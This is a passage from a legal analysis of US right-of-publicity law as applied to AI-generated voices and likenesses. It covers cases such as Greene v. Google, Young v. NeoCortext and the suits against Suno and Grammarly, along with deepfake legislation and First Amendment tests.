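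Google denies this. Its spokesperson José Castañeda said the voice is based on a paid professional actor, according to Particle.news' *David Greene Sues Google, Alleging NotebookLM Cloned His Voice*. If so, section 3344 may not help Greene, because *Midler* held that the statute does not cover the use of another person's voice. Using an actor would not by itself defeat his judge-made claim. Ford's agency had also paid a professional, and it lost because it had told her to copy Midler.

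Greene's evidence of resemblance is mixed. He hired a voice-recognition company to compare the artificial host with recordings from his programmes. The company gave a confidence score of 53–60% on a scale from −100% to 100%, and it considers any score above 50% "relatively high" evidence that two samples come from the same speaker. It also found little or no similarity between the host and other NPR presenters. Its chief executive concluded that Google had trained its model on Greene's voice.

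The score does not establish that much. It measures how alike two voices sound, so an actor who naturally sounds like Greene could produce the same result. The comparison with other NPR presenters helps to rule out a general public-radio manner as the explanation, but a court would also need to know how often unrelated American men of Greene's age score above 50%. The press reactions also vary in how directly they support Greene. A writer for the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, thought that one voice "sounded eerily like" him. In the passage Greene quotes from a travel-industry website, the writer says only that the hosts had the flow of a typical NPR explainer.

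No court has yet weighed this evidence. Greene sued Google in a California state court in January 2026, using only state law. Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that his claims were really about copying his broadcasts and so fell under federal copyright law. On 23 July, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sent the case back to state court in *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026). Judge Charles Breyer held that the claims concern the voice Google's software produces, rather than any copying of recordings to make it.

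That order settled only which court would hear the case. Breyer did not rule on Google's motion to dismiss. Coats (2026), in *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*, reported on 29 October that a California state judge had since overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that the plaintiff would have no valid claim even if every allegation were true. Google must therefore answer the lawsuit, but Greene still has to prove that the voice is recognisably his and that Google is responsible for the resemblance.

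### Why copyright does not displace a voice claim

Google's argument was about preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress wanted a single national system of copyright, so the Copyright Act overrides state claims that would duplicate it. Under the test that the District Court applied, the Act displaces a state claim only if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

1. Is the claim about the kind of thing that copyright covers, such as a song, a photograph or a sound recording?
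2. Is the right that the plaintiff asserts equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, adapting, distributing or publicly performing a work?

Nearly every voice claim involves a recording, so a court must first decide whether the complaint concerns the recorded performance or the person's identity. In *Laws v. Sony Music* (2006), the singer Debra Laws objected to the use of a sample from her recording in someone else's song. In *Fleet v. CBS* (1996), actors objected to the distribution of a film in which they had performed. Copyright law displaced both claims because the defendants had exploited only the recorded performance. Ford's agency, by contrast, had a licence for the song but imitated Midler's voice, which the licence did not cover. The same distinction applies to photographs. In 2001, a court allowed surfers pictured in an Abercrombie & Fitch catalogue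 to sue over the use of their likenesses, even though the photograph was copyrighted.

Google argued that Greene's case resembled *Laws* because he accused it of using his broadcasts to develop the software. The District Court answered that this was only the alleged means of imitating him. Greene would have the same complaint if Google had achieved the resemblance in some other way. Judge Breyer also reasoned that a recording can contain a whole performance, but no single recording fixes a whole voice. Finally, Google argued that *Midler* involved a human mimic. Breyer replied that *Midler* was about imitating a voice, whoever or whatever does the imitating.

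The judge answered no at the first step, so he did not need to reach the second. He warned that copyright law would displace Greene's unfair competition claim to the extent that it treated copying itself as the wrong. This gives plaintiffs a reason to focus on what the software produces. Whether training on a voice is a use of someone's identity is a separate issue. Book narrators and others are suing over the use of their voices to develop AI, and MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported in August that Google and Meta had asked judges to dismiss the cases.

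The *Lovo* decision fits this account. Oetken dismissed the copyright claim over the voice clones because the Copyright Act expressly permits sound-alike recordings. He allowed the publicity claim over them, explaining in a footnote that copyright does not displace New York's statute because the statute protects identity.

The combined result is slightly odd. The singer can sue if an app clones their voice for the drink advert without using any original sound, but if the app uses two seconds of the singer's real recording, a claim about that clip probably belongs to whoever owns the recording, which may be a record company.

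AI companies have a reasonable objection to this arrangement. Congress knowingly allowed sound-alike recordings, so a state that punishes the same imitation arguably takes away a freedom Congress granted. Kozinski made a similar point in *White*, and the conflict became sharper in a later case about airport bars modelled on the television comedy *Cheers*. The studio had licensed the show's characters to the operator, but in 1997 the Ninth Circuit still let two of the actors sue over robots that resembled them.

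The usual reply is that Congress limited only copyright and did not say that anyone may use a famous singer's voice to sell cars. This seems right for adverts, where the imitation trades on the singer's reputation. It is less convincing when someone imitates a singer in a new song and makes clear who is really performing. The *Greene* order also carries limited weight here, because Google had to overcome the federal courts' presumption that a case should stay in state court. A court considering preemption as an ordinary defence would not start with that presumption.

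### Accidents, friends and shared styles

None of these cases fully settles what happens when a resemblance is accidental, when only a few people can recognise the voice, or when the resemblance lies in a way of speaking that many people share. AI makes all three situations more common because a single artificial voice can reach millions of listeners, some of whom will think it sounds like somebody they know.

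Suppose company B's app offers a stock narrator based on a hired actor, and the narrator happens to sound like a radio presenter whom nobody at the company had heard of. The presenter should lose under *Midler* because the company did not deliberately imitate anyone. New York's statute does not state the same requirement, but it covers the use of the plaintiff's voice, and the hired actor's natural voice belongs to the actor. When Oetken dismissed the trademark claim, he saw the danger of a rule based on resemblance alone, which would let Lehrman sue a newcomer to the profession who sounded like him.

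The company's production records would usually settle such a case. They should include the instructions to the casting agent, the actor's studio recordings and any reference clips the engineers used. If the unprocessed recordings already sound like the presenter, and nobody chose the actor for that reason, the company has a strong defence. If the resemblance appeared only after engineers adjusted the voice, the presenter's lawyers should ask what sound they were aiming for. Google could test its account of the NotebookLM voice by letting experts compare the actor's recordings with the voices of Greene and the artificial host.

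Evidence of intent can also come from outside the studio. In May 2024 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice called Sky after the actress Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her. OpenAI said that another actress had recorded it in her own natural voice. But Johansson had earlier turned down an offer to voice the product, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted the word "her", the title of a film in which Johansson plays an AI. The singer in *Midler* had also turned down an offer. A refused offer shows that the company knew whose voice it wanted and makes coincidence harder to believe, though it does not prove imitation.

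A voice that only friends can recognise raises the opposite problem. If a user uploads a recording of the neighbour and has the app read out a drink advert in that voice, the imitation is plainly deliberate, but the neighbour fails the *Midler* test because the voice is not widely known. That limit fits badly with the court's own reasoning, since Judge Noonan linked voice to identity by observing that we know a friend from a few words on the telephone. New York law is more favourable because the test is whether the person is recognisable, and a husband's recognition was enough to send the bathing photograph to a jury.

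Friends are imperfect witnesses, because they may hear a resemblance once someone has suggested it. A fairer test would be to play them the advert among several similar voices, without saying whose voice was at issue, and record how many picked out the neighbour. The uploaded file would be better evidence, because it would prove where the voice came from and leave only the question of whether anyone could recognise the result. Without the file, a match between the advert and an unknown person's voice could easily be a coincidence.

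Style is the hardest trait to separate from identity. Many singers growl, and many public-radio presenters speak in the same relaxed, slightly hesitant way. Waits's lawyer conceded at trial that a musical style was not protected, and the jury considered only Waits's voice. Similarly, the court in *Lohan* accepted that a digital character could be a portrait but ruled against Lohan because this one depicted a generic young woman at the beach. By that reasoning, the accordion-led folk-punk that Suno allegedly produces in response to Franz Nicolay's name would not identify him unless the singing also sounded like his.

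*White* makes this boundary less secure, since individually common features can together point to one person. A plaintiff should therefore have to show that listeners think of that plaintiff in particular and not just of the genre. An artificial voice allows a fairly direct test of this. The NotebookLM hosts use filler words and conversational phrasing, which the software can leave out. If listeners still identify Greene when the male host reads a plain list of words, the resemblance is in the voice. If they no longer do, they were probably responding to a manner of speaking that he shares with many other presenters.

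## What counts as using someone's identity

A recognisable plaintiff must also show that the defendant used their identity and, in most states, that the use was commercial. Ford and Frito-Lay could hardly dispute this, because each had broadcast the imitation in an advert for its own product. With an AI likeness, several acts might count as use: training a model on the person's pictures, holding a model that can depict them, generating an image, showing it in the company's own marketing, or a user's publishing it. Whether any of these acts is commercial depends partly on the wording of each state's law.

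### Three definitions of commercial use

California's section 3344, New York's privacy statute and the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition* (1995) all require the use of someone's identity to be linked to business, but they describe that link differently. This *Restatement* is separate from the one on tort law that adopted Prosser's four privacy wrongs.

| | California section 3344 | New York sections 50 and 51 | *Restatement of Unfair Competition* |
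|---|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | "On or in products, merchandise, or goods", or to advertise or sell goods or services | "For advertising purposes, or for the purposes of trade" | In advertising, on merchandise, or in connection with services the defendant provides |
| Knowledge | The defendant must use the identity knowingly | Matters only for exemplary (punitive) damages | Not part of the definition |
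| Consent | Prior consent | Prior written consent | Consent |
| Main exclusions | News, public affairs, sports coverage and political campaigns | News, commentary and most creative work | News, commentary, entertainment, fiction and non-fiction, in ordinary cases |

These differences affect company B, whose app made the drink advert. Under California's wording, the singer could argue that their likeness is "in" a product, even if B never advertised with it. B could answer that it sells a service, which that phrase does not mention. California judges also require a direct connection between the use and the defendant's commercial purpose. The *Restatement* does mention services, but it covers only someone who appropriates the "commercial value" of an identity, and the neighbour's identity may have none. New York's "trade" is the vaguest of the three terms and does not require B to have known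 whom it was depicting.

### Training and the stored ability

Training a model on photographs uses them in the ordinary sense, since the developer copies them and adjusts the model to reproduce what they show. Training is harder to call a commercial use of one person's identity, because no customer sees that person at this stage.

*In re Hearst Communications State Right of Publicity Statute Cases*, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, raised a similar difficulty. Twenty named plaintiffs objected that Hearst had sold or rented lists of magazine subscribers that included their names, but they did not allege that anyone had made the names public. Judge Ronnie Abrams began her opinion by writing that they "readily admit that there has been no violation of the right of publicity". A trained model may let someone make a new advert with a person's face, which a subscriber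 list does not, although a developer can argue that a face in a training set is even less visible than a name on a list.

The musicians suing Suno rely on this lasting ability. In their August complaint, *Isbell v. Suno, Inc* (2026), they argue that Suno took their identities when it trained its model, and that the finished model is a product containing them. They call a musician's name a "retrieval key" because typing it alone produces a song, a description and a picture that evoke the musician. When someone entered "buddy guy", Suno returned a slow electric blues whose vocals, they allege, evoke the Chicago guitarist Buddy Guy's. Because the prompt contained only his name, they attribute everything else that evokes him to Suno. They also allege that Suno trained or substantially retrained three versions between May 2025 and March 2026, encoding their identities again each time. On this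 theory, Suno used Jason Isbell's identity whenever it trained a new model, even if no customer ever typed his name.

According to *Your voice is not a genre* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026), Suno responds that a prompt is the user's act and that its training data has no field for artists' names. Suno also says it trained its newest model, v6, only on licensed music. The plaintiffs reply that v6 still imitates named artists. Licensed training would not settle the matter anyway, because owning a recording does not necessarily give a record company the singer's publicity right.

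FindLaw, a legal information service, notes that no court has decided whether publicity laws apply to AI training and generated music. Visual artists have sued the companies behind several image generators, partly over publicity rights. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of their claims in 2023 but let them amend, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *The Generative AI Journey Continues*. On the publicity claims, he found no specific facts showing that the companies had used these artists' names to sell their products.

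Consent also differs at each stage. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, by Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI (2026), separates training from inference (running the finished model on a request) and from dissemination. Someone who agrees to training makes a single yes-or-no choice and then has no direct control over what the model produces. The paper proposes checking each request against conditions set by the rights holder, such as no advertising. By the reasoning in *Pavesich*, the insurance case, a singer who lets a developer train on their recordings has not obviously agreed to endorse a drink.

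The same problem affects people who make replicas of themselves. In the symposium collection *Deepfakes* (Binker Cosen, Rothman and colleagues, 2026), Makena Binker Cosen describes consumer services that build a lasting voice or image model from a few recordings or photographs. The customer consents to the replica's creation, but the company that hosts it gradually takes control of what it later does.

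### Reface and its catalogue

Courts considered a more visible use of identity in a case about the face-swapping app Reface. Its maker, NeoCortext, had included clips of Kyland Young, a contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, in the app's searchable catalogue. The free version stamped each face-swapped clip with "made with reface app", and a button beneath it let users pay $5.99 a week or $36.99 for life to remove the mark.

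Young sued under section 3344 on behalf of a proposed class of Californians. He described the marked clips as "teasers" that advertised the subscription and the unmarked ones as products that NeoCortext sold. NeoCortext replied that it had not "knowingly" used him because it did not necessarily know he was in its catalogue. Judge Wesley Hsu let the claim proceed in *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc.*, decided in September 2023. At that stage, it was enough for Young to allege that the company had gathered images of him under his name and offered them for users to alter.

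The Ninth Circuit upheld the decision in *Young v. NeoCortext, Inc.* (2024). The judges reasoned that even if the statute requires knowledge of the specific person, a database that users can search by name supports the inference that the company knew who was in it. They also held that the watermark could plausibly advertise the paid version.

The appeal ruling helps plaintiffs, but it is narrow. The court assumed that Young's allegations were true, and it marked the decision as non-precedential, so later courts need not follow it. It relied on the watermarked clips as advertising and did not decide whether selling an unmarked clip would be enough. Judge Hsu had also distinguished the catalogue from the software. Young objected to the inclusion of his name and image, not to a program that merges two photographs. NeoCortext's lawyers suggested at the hearing that the app might simply search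 the web when a user typed a name, and Hsu accepted that this could affect the company's liability.

Company B's position is therefore uncertain. Its app has a text box rather than a catalogue, and the box accepts the singer's name as readily as an invented one. B has not listed the singer or chosen any clips. But *Young* weakens the argument that the prompt is entirely the user's act. Hsu thought that users were exercising their own freedom of speech when they made images with Reface, yet he still allowed a claim against the company for its part, so the same output can involve both the user's expression and the company's commercial use.

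### The experts in Grammarly

The writing assistant Grammarly used experts' names, but not their faces or voices, in Expert Review, a feature it launched in August 2025 for customers who paid $12 a month. The software read a customer's draft, selected suitable experts and placed comments under their names beside particular passages. In her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), the investigative journalist Julia Angwin reproduces advice that appeared under her name, such as "Sharpen the opening". She had not given it, and she learned of the feature from another journalist's article. The experts ranged from Stephen King to what Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* calls "more obscure academics", some of them dead.

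Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, in New York on 11 March 2026 for herself and hundreds of others, under California and New York law. Grammarly disabled the feature the same day, according to *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* (Schneider, 2026).

If the allegations are accurate, use should be easier to prove here than in the Suno case, because Superhuman itself selected real names and displayed them in a paid feature. Its best answer is probably that it was telling customers where an idea came from. Customers who clicked on a comment saw that Angwin had "inspired" it, and a textbook may summarise Stephen King's advice on writing without his permission. But a textbook reports what King has said, whereas Grammarly attached Angwin's name to new advice about a draft she had never read, and she says she might disagree with that advice.

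Schneider, a lawyer who advises businesses, concludes that publicity risk often arises when a company designs its product, while copyright risk often arises when it trains its model. Angwin's complaint fits that pattern. She alleges that Grammarly analysed her published work, but her claims concern the display of her name. If Grammarly had given the same advice without names, most of her case would not exist, even though the company would have used her writing in the same way.

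### The company's adverts and the user's posts

Plaintiffs have the strongest case when a company uses their likeness in its own marketing. The basketball player LeBron James is suing the makers of an AI sports-betting app over generated pictures of him in its promotional material, according to gen-ai.news' *LeBron James Sues Sports-Betting App for Using AI-Generated Images of Him* (2026). The use of AI hardly changes the legal question, because the complaint would be much the same if the company had hired a lookalike.

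Ordinary people have brought similar claims against websites that sell information. Orrick's *District Court allows state claims concerning the use of individuals’ likenesses* (2022) describes a proposed class action over "teaser" profiles, which showed real people's details to attract paying members. A California federal judge let the case proceed. Bloomberg Law's *Ancestry.com Trims Suit Over Teachers, Students Likeness in Ads* (2026) reports that another judge in the same district let part of a case against the genealogy company Ancestry go forward in March 2026. The lead plaintiff is a former schoolteacher who had no connection with the company.

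A generator's operator takes the same risk if its home page shows a sample video of the singer. The Isbell plaintiffs allege that Suno encouraged paid marketing partners to advertise what it could produce from musicians' names. If they prove that the adverts named particular musicians, those musicians will have a much more conventional claim than the one about training.

Whether a user who publishes a video has used someone's identity depends on the user's purpose. Someone who posts the drink advert to sell the drink has used the singer's likeness in advertising under all three definitions. Someone who makes the same video as a joke for friends probably has not. Company B did the same work and charged the same fee in both cases, so the user's purpose cannot fully determine whether B itself made commercial use of the likeness.

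### Whether a paid generator uses everyone it can depict

On the broadest theory, a company that charges for image or music generation makes commercial use of every person its model can reproduce. Subscribers pay for what an app can do, and the ability to produce famous people may be a considerable part of its appeal. California's statute covers use "in products", whether or not the company advertises that ability. There is also some evidence that companies will pay for permission. According to the complaint in *Isbell v. Suno, Inc.*, Suno's competitor Udio plans to let users make songs with the voices of artists who opt in, and to pay those artists. A company that offers the same ability without permission avoids that cost.

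The main objection is that the fee is only weakly connected to any one person. If a $20 monthly subscription gave access to a model that can depict 10,000 people, and the whole fee were payment for their identities, each person would account for a fifth of a cent. Most subscribers would never request most of those people, and a person whom no subscriber had requested would struggle to identify an injury. Publishers and search engines also profit from real people's names, and the law does not normally treat an encyclopaedia as an advert for the people it describes.

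The theory also has no obvious limit. An app that accepts uploaded photographs can depict anyone, so under the theory its operator would be using every living person's identity. Its defenders can avoid this result by limiting the theory to identities that the company supplied through training. That limit would explain why the musicians emphasise prompts containing only a name, but it would still give a claim to thousands of people whom the app had never depicted.

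A narrower rule seems better, under which a company uses someone's identity when it singles that person out, as Reface and Grammarly allegedly did, or when it supplies the identity and delivers a recognisable depiction to a paying customer. The ability to depict someone should not be enough on its own, just as an impressionist who can do fifty voices uses none of them while silent. Under this rule, the singer has a plausible claim against company B once the app returns the drink video, though no appeal court has tested it.

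Lawyers could use the company's own records to examine how closely its income depends on real people. From request logs, they could calculate what share of paid outputs came from requests naming a celebrity. If the company has ever blocked such names, they could also compare cancellations before and after the change. A sharp rise would suggest that customers had been paying partly for the celebrities, while no change would support the view that the celebrities are incidental.

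### Harms without a sale

Many of the worst uses of AI likenesses are not commercial. Kirkpatrick cites a 2019 study that found 96% of deepfake videos online were non-consensual pornography. A pupil who makes a sexual image of a classmate and sends it to friends has not used her likeness in advertising or on a product, so section 3344 and New York's sections 50 and 51 are unlikely to apply. California's judge-made claim may help, since it extends to non-commercial advantage. If the pupil used an app that charges to undress people in photographs, the classmate could also try to sue its operator for using her likeness in a paid product. She would have to explain why the operator, and not just the pupil, had used it.

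Fraud fits the claim badly for a different reason. A caller who clones a daughter's voice to get money from her parents wants to profit, but is not trading in goods or services. The parents have lost the money, and they already have a fraud claim if they can find the caller. Political deception is even further from commerce. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls sold nothing, and section 3344 expressly exempts uses in connection with political campaigns.

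Legislators have responded mainly to sexual images. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. It covers realistic computer-made images, which it calls "digital forgeries", as well as threats to publish. If the person is an adult, prosecutors must show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence for publication is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Since 19 May 2026, hosting platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against platforms that don't comply.

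The Act does not require a commercial purpose, but it gives the victim no right to sue. It also does not punish someone who makes an image and keeps it secret, although Kirkpatrick considers doing so a wrong in itself.

The DEFIANCE bill would let people depicted in sexual deepfakes sue under federal law. Instead of proving a loss, a plaintiff could choose an award of up to $150,000, or up to $250,000 if the image was connected with sexual assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in January 2026, shortly after users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of real people on a large scale. Those images also led to lawsuits. The Senate had passed an earlier version in 2024, but the House never voted on it. The current bill will lapse unless the House approves it and it becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027.

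Denmark's government proposed a much broader rule in 2025. An amendment to its copyright law would let people object when someone else publishes a realistic digital imitation of their appearance or voice without their consent, whether or not money is involved. Satire and parody would remain lawful, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. The neighbour could use this rule against the drink advert without showing that their face had any market value. Neither American measure would help them, because the video is not sexual.

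The Danish government wanted the change to take effect on 31 March 2026. In April 2026, Hutiri and colleagues wrote that Denmark had already changed its law, but they cite a news report from 2025, when the measure was still a proposal. Their statement is therefore weak evidence that the Danish parliament adopted it.

### The cost of suing over one replica

Even a clear commercial use may not be worth a lawsuit. De Lima (2026) argues in *Can the Right of Publicity Survive AI?* that generative AI has made it almost free to copy someone's face or voice, while finding the copy, tracing its source and obtaining a remedy cost more than almost any single claim is worth.

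In the neighbour's case, for example, someone has to notice the drink advert and tell the neighbour. If the account is anonymous, a lawyer may need a court order to make the social network disclose who runs it, and that person may live abroad or have no money. California's $750 minimum award would not pay for much of this work. The state also makes the losing side pay the winner's legal fees, which helps a plaintiff with strong evidence but is a serious risk for one who is unsure of winning.

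Delay can defeat a claim too. A Japanese voice actor asked a Tokyo court to order the removal of more than 180 TikTok videos that used a clone of his voice. The Tokyo Ticker reports that he lost in September 2026 because the videos and the account were already gone. The court did say that using a person's voice to exploit its commercial appeal can infringe publicity rights, which may help other claimants.

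Fixed awards and class actions are the usual remedies when individual damages are too small to justify a lawsuit. DEFIANCE's $150,000 would justify hiring a lawyer over a single image, if the defendant could pay. A smaller sum can work if many people share one case. If Reface's catalogue contained 10,000 eligible Californians, the state's $750 minimum would come to $7.5 million. Angwin's lawyers likewise argue in the Grammarly case that individual damages may be too small to justify separate lawsuits, but her proposed class is smaller. For 500 people, the California minimum would total $375,000, so a large recovery would depend on proving actual losses or taking Grammarly's profits from the feature.

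Lawyers can also spread their costs over many similar cases, since later cases are presumably cheaper to bring once a firm has prepared the first. In *Ratchford v. Orange Lantern, Inc.* (2024), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, models said that a nightclub had promoted itself with their pictures. The judge noted that the same lawyers had brought numerous such cases around the country for groups of models and influencers, and that most had ended without a ruling on the main claims.

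A class action works only if the members' claims are sufficiently alike. Reface and Grammarly kept lists of real people and allegedly treated everyone on them the same way, so a court could use the lists to settle many questions for the whole class at once. The Suno case is harder to run as a class action, because showing that one song identifies Buddy Guy doesn't show that another identifies Jason Isbell. State laws also differ, and Schneider notes that most courts apply the law of the place where the person depicted lives, which could divide a national class into many smaller ones.

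The neighbour would gain little from a class action against company B, which handled a single upload at one user's request. The neighbour's best hope of sharing the cost would be to find other people whose identities the same advertiser had used, which requires knowing who the advertiser is.

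## Free speech limits on the right of publicity

A plaintiff who proves that a company used their identity commercially may still lose under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. The amendment limits private lawsuits as well as criminal laws, because a court that awards damages over a film or a drawing uses the state's power to penalise expression. A right to stop other people from depicting someone therefore conflicts with the amendment almost by definition.

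Advertising cases are easy to decide because courts give less protection to commercial speech (roughly, speech that proposes a sale) and none to misleading adverts. For this reason, Ford and Frito-Lay could not defend their imitations as free expression. The difficult cases concern things that people buy or watch for their own sake, such as films, games, songs and T-shirts, which remain protected even when sold for profit.

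According to Goodyear, one advantage of publicity law is that courts have already built free speech limits into it, whereas the TAKE IT DOWN Act has no First Amendment exceptions for the images platforms must remove. But courts disagree on what those limits are. They use at least four tests, and the same AI video can pass one and fail another.

### The human cannonball

The U.S. Supreme Court has decided only one right-of-publicity case. In August 1972, Hugo Zacchini was performing at a county fair in Ohio, where a cannon shot him into a net about 200 feet away. He asked a freelance reporter not to film him. The reporter's producer told him to return the next day and film the act anyway, and the television station showed all 15 seconds of it on its late news, with friendly commentary. Zacchini sued for $25,000.

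Ohio's highest court ruled for the station because the act was a matter of public interest. In *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting Co.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision 5–4. Justice Byron White reasoned that people who could see the act free on television would be less willing to pay to see it at the fair. He wrote that the Constitution did not entitle the station to broadcast Zacchini's whole act without paying him, just as it would not entitle the station to broadcast a copyrighted play without paying the copyright owner.

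The facts were unusually favourable to the plaintiff. The station had taken everything Zacchini had to sell, not just his name or picture. He wanted payment and did not ask the court to stop the broadcast, so the public would lose nothing if he won. White said that Zacchini would recover nothing if the publicity had brought more people to the fair. White also noted in a footnote that nobody was trying to stop the station from staging its own human cannonball act.

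Because of that footnote, the decision is a limited guide to AI. The station copied a real performance, whereas a generator creates one that never happened. If an app produced a video of Zacchini flying over a different fairground, his lawyers could argue that it would keep audiences away just as the news clip did, but the Court did not consider imitation. The drink advert is even further from *Zacchini* because it exploits the singer's reputation without reproducing an act.

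Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, thought even the phrase "entire act" was unclear. The act had probably begun with several minutes of fanfare, in which case the station had shown only the end of it. He feared editors would drop newsworthy footage to avoid being sued. Powell would have first asked how the station used the film, and would have protected any genuine news report.

### Transformative use

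California's courts developed the most influential test. Gary Saderup, an artist, sold prints and T-shirts of his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges, a comedy act whose members had died. The company that owned their publicity rights sued him. In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001), the California Supreme Court upheld an award of his $75,000 profit and $150,000 in legal fees.

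Justice Stanley Mosk, writing for a unanimous court, borrowed part of copyright's fair use doctrine. Under his transformative use test, a court decides whether the likeness is one of the "raw materials" of an original work or "the very sum and substance of the work in question". The defendant must have added significant expression beyond the likeness itself. Judges may not consider the artistic quality of the addition. In a close case, they can also consider where the work's value comes from. The First Amendment will normally protect the work if its value comes mainly from the artist's creativity, skill or reputation. Even if the value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame, the artist can still win by showing enough new expression.

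Mosk reasoned partly that parodies do little damage to the market the right protects, because a fan who wants a picture of a star will not usually accept a parody instead. Saderup argued that every portrait involves creative choices. Mosk agreed but held that Saderup had used his skill to make conventional pictures that exploited the Stooges' fame. He contrasted them with Andy Warhol's silkscreens of Marilyn Monroe and Elvis Presley, which he read as ironic comment on celebrity. Warhol's prints are also recognisable pictures of famous people, and Mosk cited a book about Warhol to explain their message. An artist whose work critics have written little about might find it harder to persuade a judge.

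The California Supreme Court had an easier case in *Winter v. DC Comics* (2003). The musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter, brothers with long white hair and albino features, objected to a comic featuring Johnny and Edgar Autumn, two half-human, half-worm villains with the same colouring. The court protected the comic because fans of the Winters would not buy it as a picture of them, even though the publisher had traded on the brothers' fame to sell copies. The court added that judges can often settle the issue before trial by looking at the work, which matters to defendants who cannot afford a long case.

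Video game cases are closer to AI because they involve realistic digital likenesses. In 2011 a California appeals court applied the transformative use test to a game that let players control realistic figures of the rock band No Doubt. Players could make the band perform in outer space, but the court held that the figures were not transformative because they were still performing rock songs, as the real band did.

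Two federal appeals courts extended this reasoning to college football in 2013. Electronic Arts had put a figure in its game that matched Ryan Hart, a former Rutgers University player, in hair, skin tone, accessories and biographical details. In *Hart v. EA*, the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and nearby states, examined the figure, its setting and the players' ability to edit it. The court found that the figure was realistic and that "the digital Ryan Hart does what the actual Ryan Hart did", which was to play college football in a stadium. It also found that the editing feature did not protect the game from liability, because otherwise a company could copy anyone and avoid liability by letting customers change details such as hair.

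A court would probably also reject an argument by Company B that users can alter the singer's appearance. The Third Circuit also held that digitizing a person's appearance is not transformative in itself. In the Reface case, Judge Hsu refused to hold at the outset that putting a user's face on a celebrity's body was transformative.

The case note *It's in the Game* (2013) points out that the Third Circuit's judges all chose the transformative use test but disagreed about its result. The Ninth Circuit also split when it ruled for another player, Sam Keller, two months later. Willamette Law Online's *In re NCAA Licensing Litig* (2013) summarises the holding as denying free speech protection to a realistic likeness placed in the setting where the player became famous. A film about a real college football player would also show him playing college football, and law professor Tushnet's blog post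 *Keller v. EA* (2013) shared another scholar's complaint that the courts were treating games worse than other media.

### Three other tests

Missouri's highest court rejected the transformative approach in *Doe v. TCI Cablevision* (2003). The comic book *Spawn* had named a villain after Tony Twist, a professional hockey player. Under the court's predominant purpose test, a product loses free speech protection if it "predominantly exploits the commercial value of an individual's identity", even if it also contains some expression. If its main purpose is to comment on the celebrity, courts give the expression more weight. The court found the name had little literary value compared with its commercial value and ruled for Twist.

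The Third Circuit called the Missouri test "subjective at best, arbitrary at worst" because it requires judges to act as art critics. The criticism is fair, but the contrast between Saderup and Warhol suggests that the transformative use test has the same problem. In AI cases, the Missouri test does have the advantage of focusing on why someone made the video, so a realistic face does not count against a work whose purpose is comment.

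The relatedness test comes from *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989). Ginger Rogers, who had danced in films with Fred Astaire, sued over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred*, which was about two fictional performers. The Second Circuit dismissed her publicity claim, holding that Oregon law would allow a celebrity's name in a film title unless the title was "wholly unrelated" to the film or was a disguised advert for something else. The *Restatement of Unfair Competition* takes a similar approach to whole works, ordinarily excluding entertainment, fiction and news from the right of publicity.

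The *Rogers* test is much easier to apply, and a film-maker can predict the result. Its weakness is that a work about a person's profession always relates to that person. Electronic Arts argued that Hart could not win because he was a football player and its game was about football. The Third Circuit refused to let the activity that had made Hart famous defeat his claim. The same objection applies to AI music. A complete synthetic album in a singer's voice, sold under the singer's name, relates to the singer, so a court applying *Rogers* literally might have to protect it.

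Courts also disagree about whether *Rogers* states a constitutional rule. According to Tushnet's post, the judges in Keller's case treated *Rogers* as a prediction about state law, which the scholar Tyler Ochoa found bizarre. The disagreement matters because a legislature can change its own publicity law but cannot override the First Amendment.

In *Sarver v. Chartier* (2016), Jeffrey Sarver, an army bomb disposal expert who had served in Iraq, said that the makers of the film *The Hurt Locker* had based its main character on him without permission. The Ninth Circuit held that applying California's publicity law to the film would restrict speech because of its content. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional standard, which requires a state to prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. The court found that California had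 no compelling interest in applying the law to the film.

The Ninth Circuit left its decision for Keller, from three years earlier, in place. It distinguished the athletes, who had invested in building a marketable performance or identity, from Sarver, who had lived a private life and served as a soldier. This distinction gives people who have commercialised their fame a stronger claim against expressive works than those who have not. It fits the labour and incentive theories of the right but is hard to justify on the dignity theory. A film-maker who recreated the neighbour with AI could cite *Sarver*, while one who recreated the singer would have to explain why *Hart* and Keller's case did not apply.

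### The advert and the satire under each test

The four tests give the same result for the drink advert and nearly the same result for the political satire, in which a user asks company B's app for a realistic video mocking a serving politician.

| Test | What the court decides | Drink advert | Political satire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative use | Whether the creator added significant expression to the likeness | Not protected, because it uses a literal imitation to sell a drink | Probably protected, but the realistic face and a familiar political setting count against it |
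| Predominant purpose | Whether the product mainly exploits the identity or comments on the person | Not protected | Protected if the mockery is its main purpose |
| Relatedness | Whether the identity relates to the work, and whether the work is a disguised advert | Not protected, because it is an openly commercial advert for an unrelated product | Protected |
| Strict scrutiny | Whether the state has a compelling interest and a narrow law | The test does not apply to misleading commercial speech, which has no protection | Protected unless the state can meet this standard |

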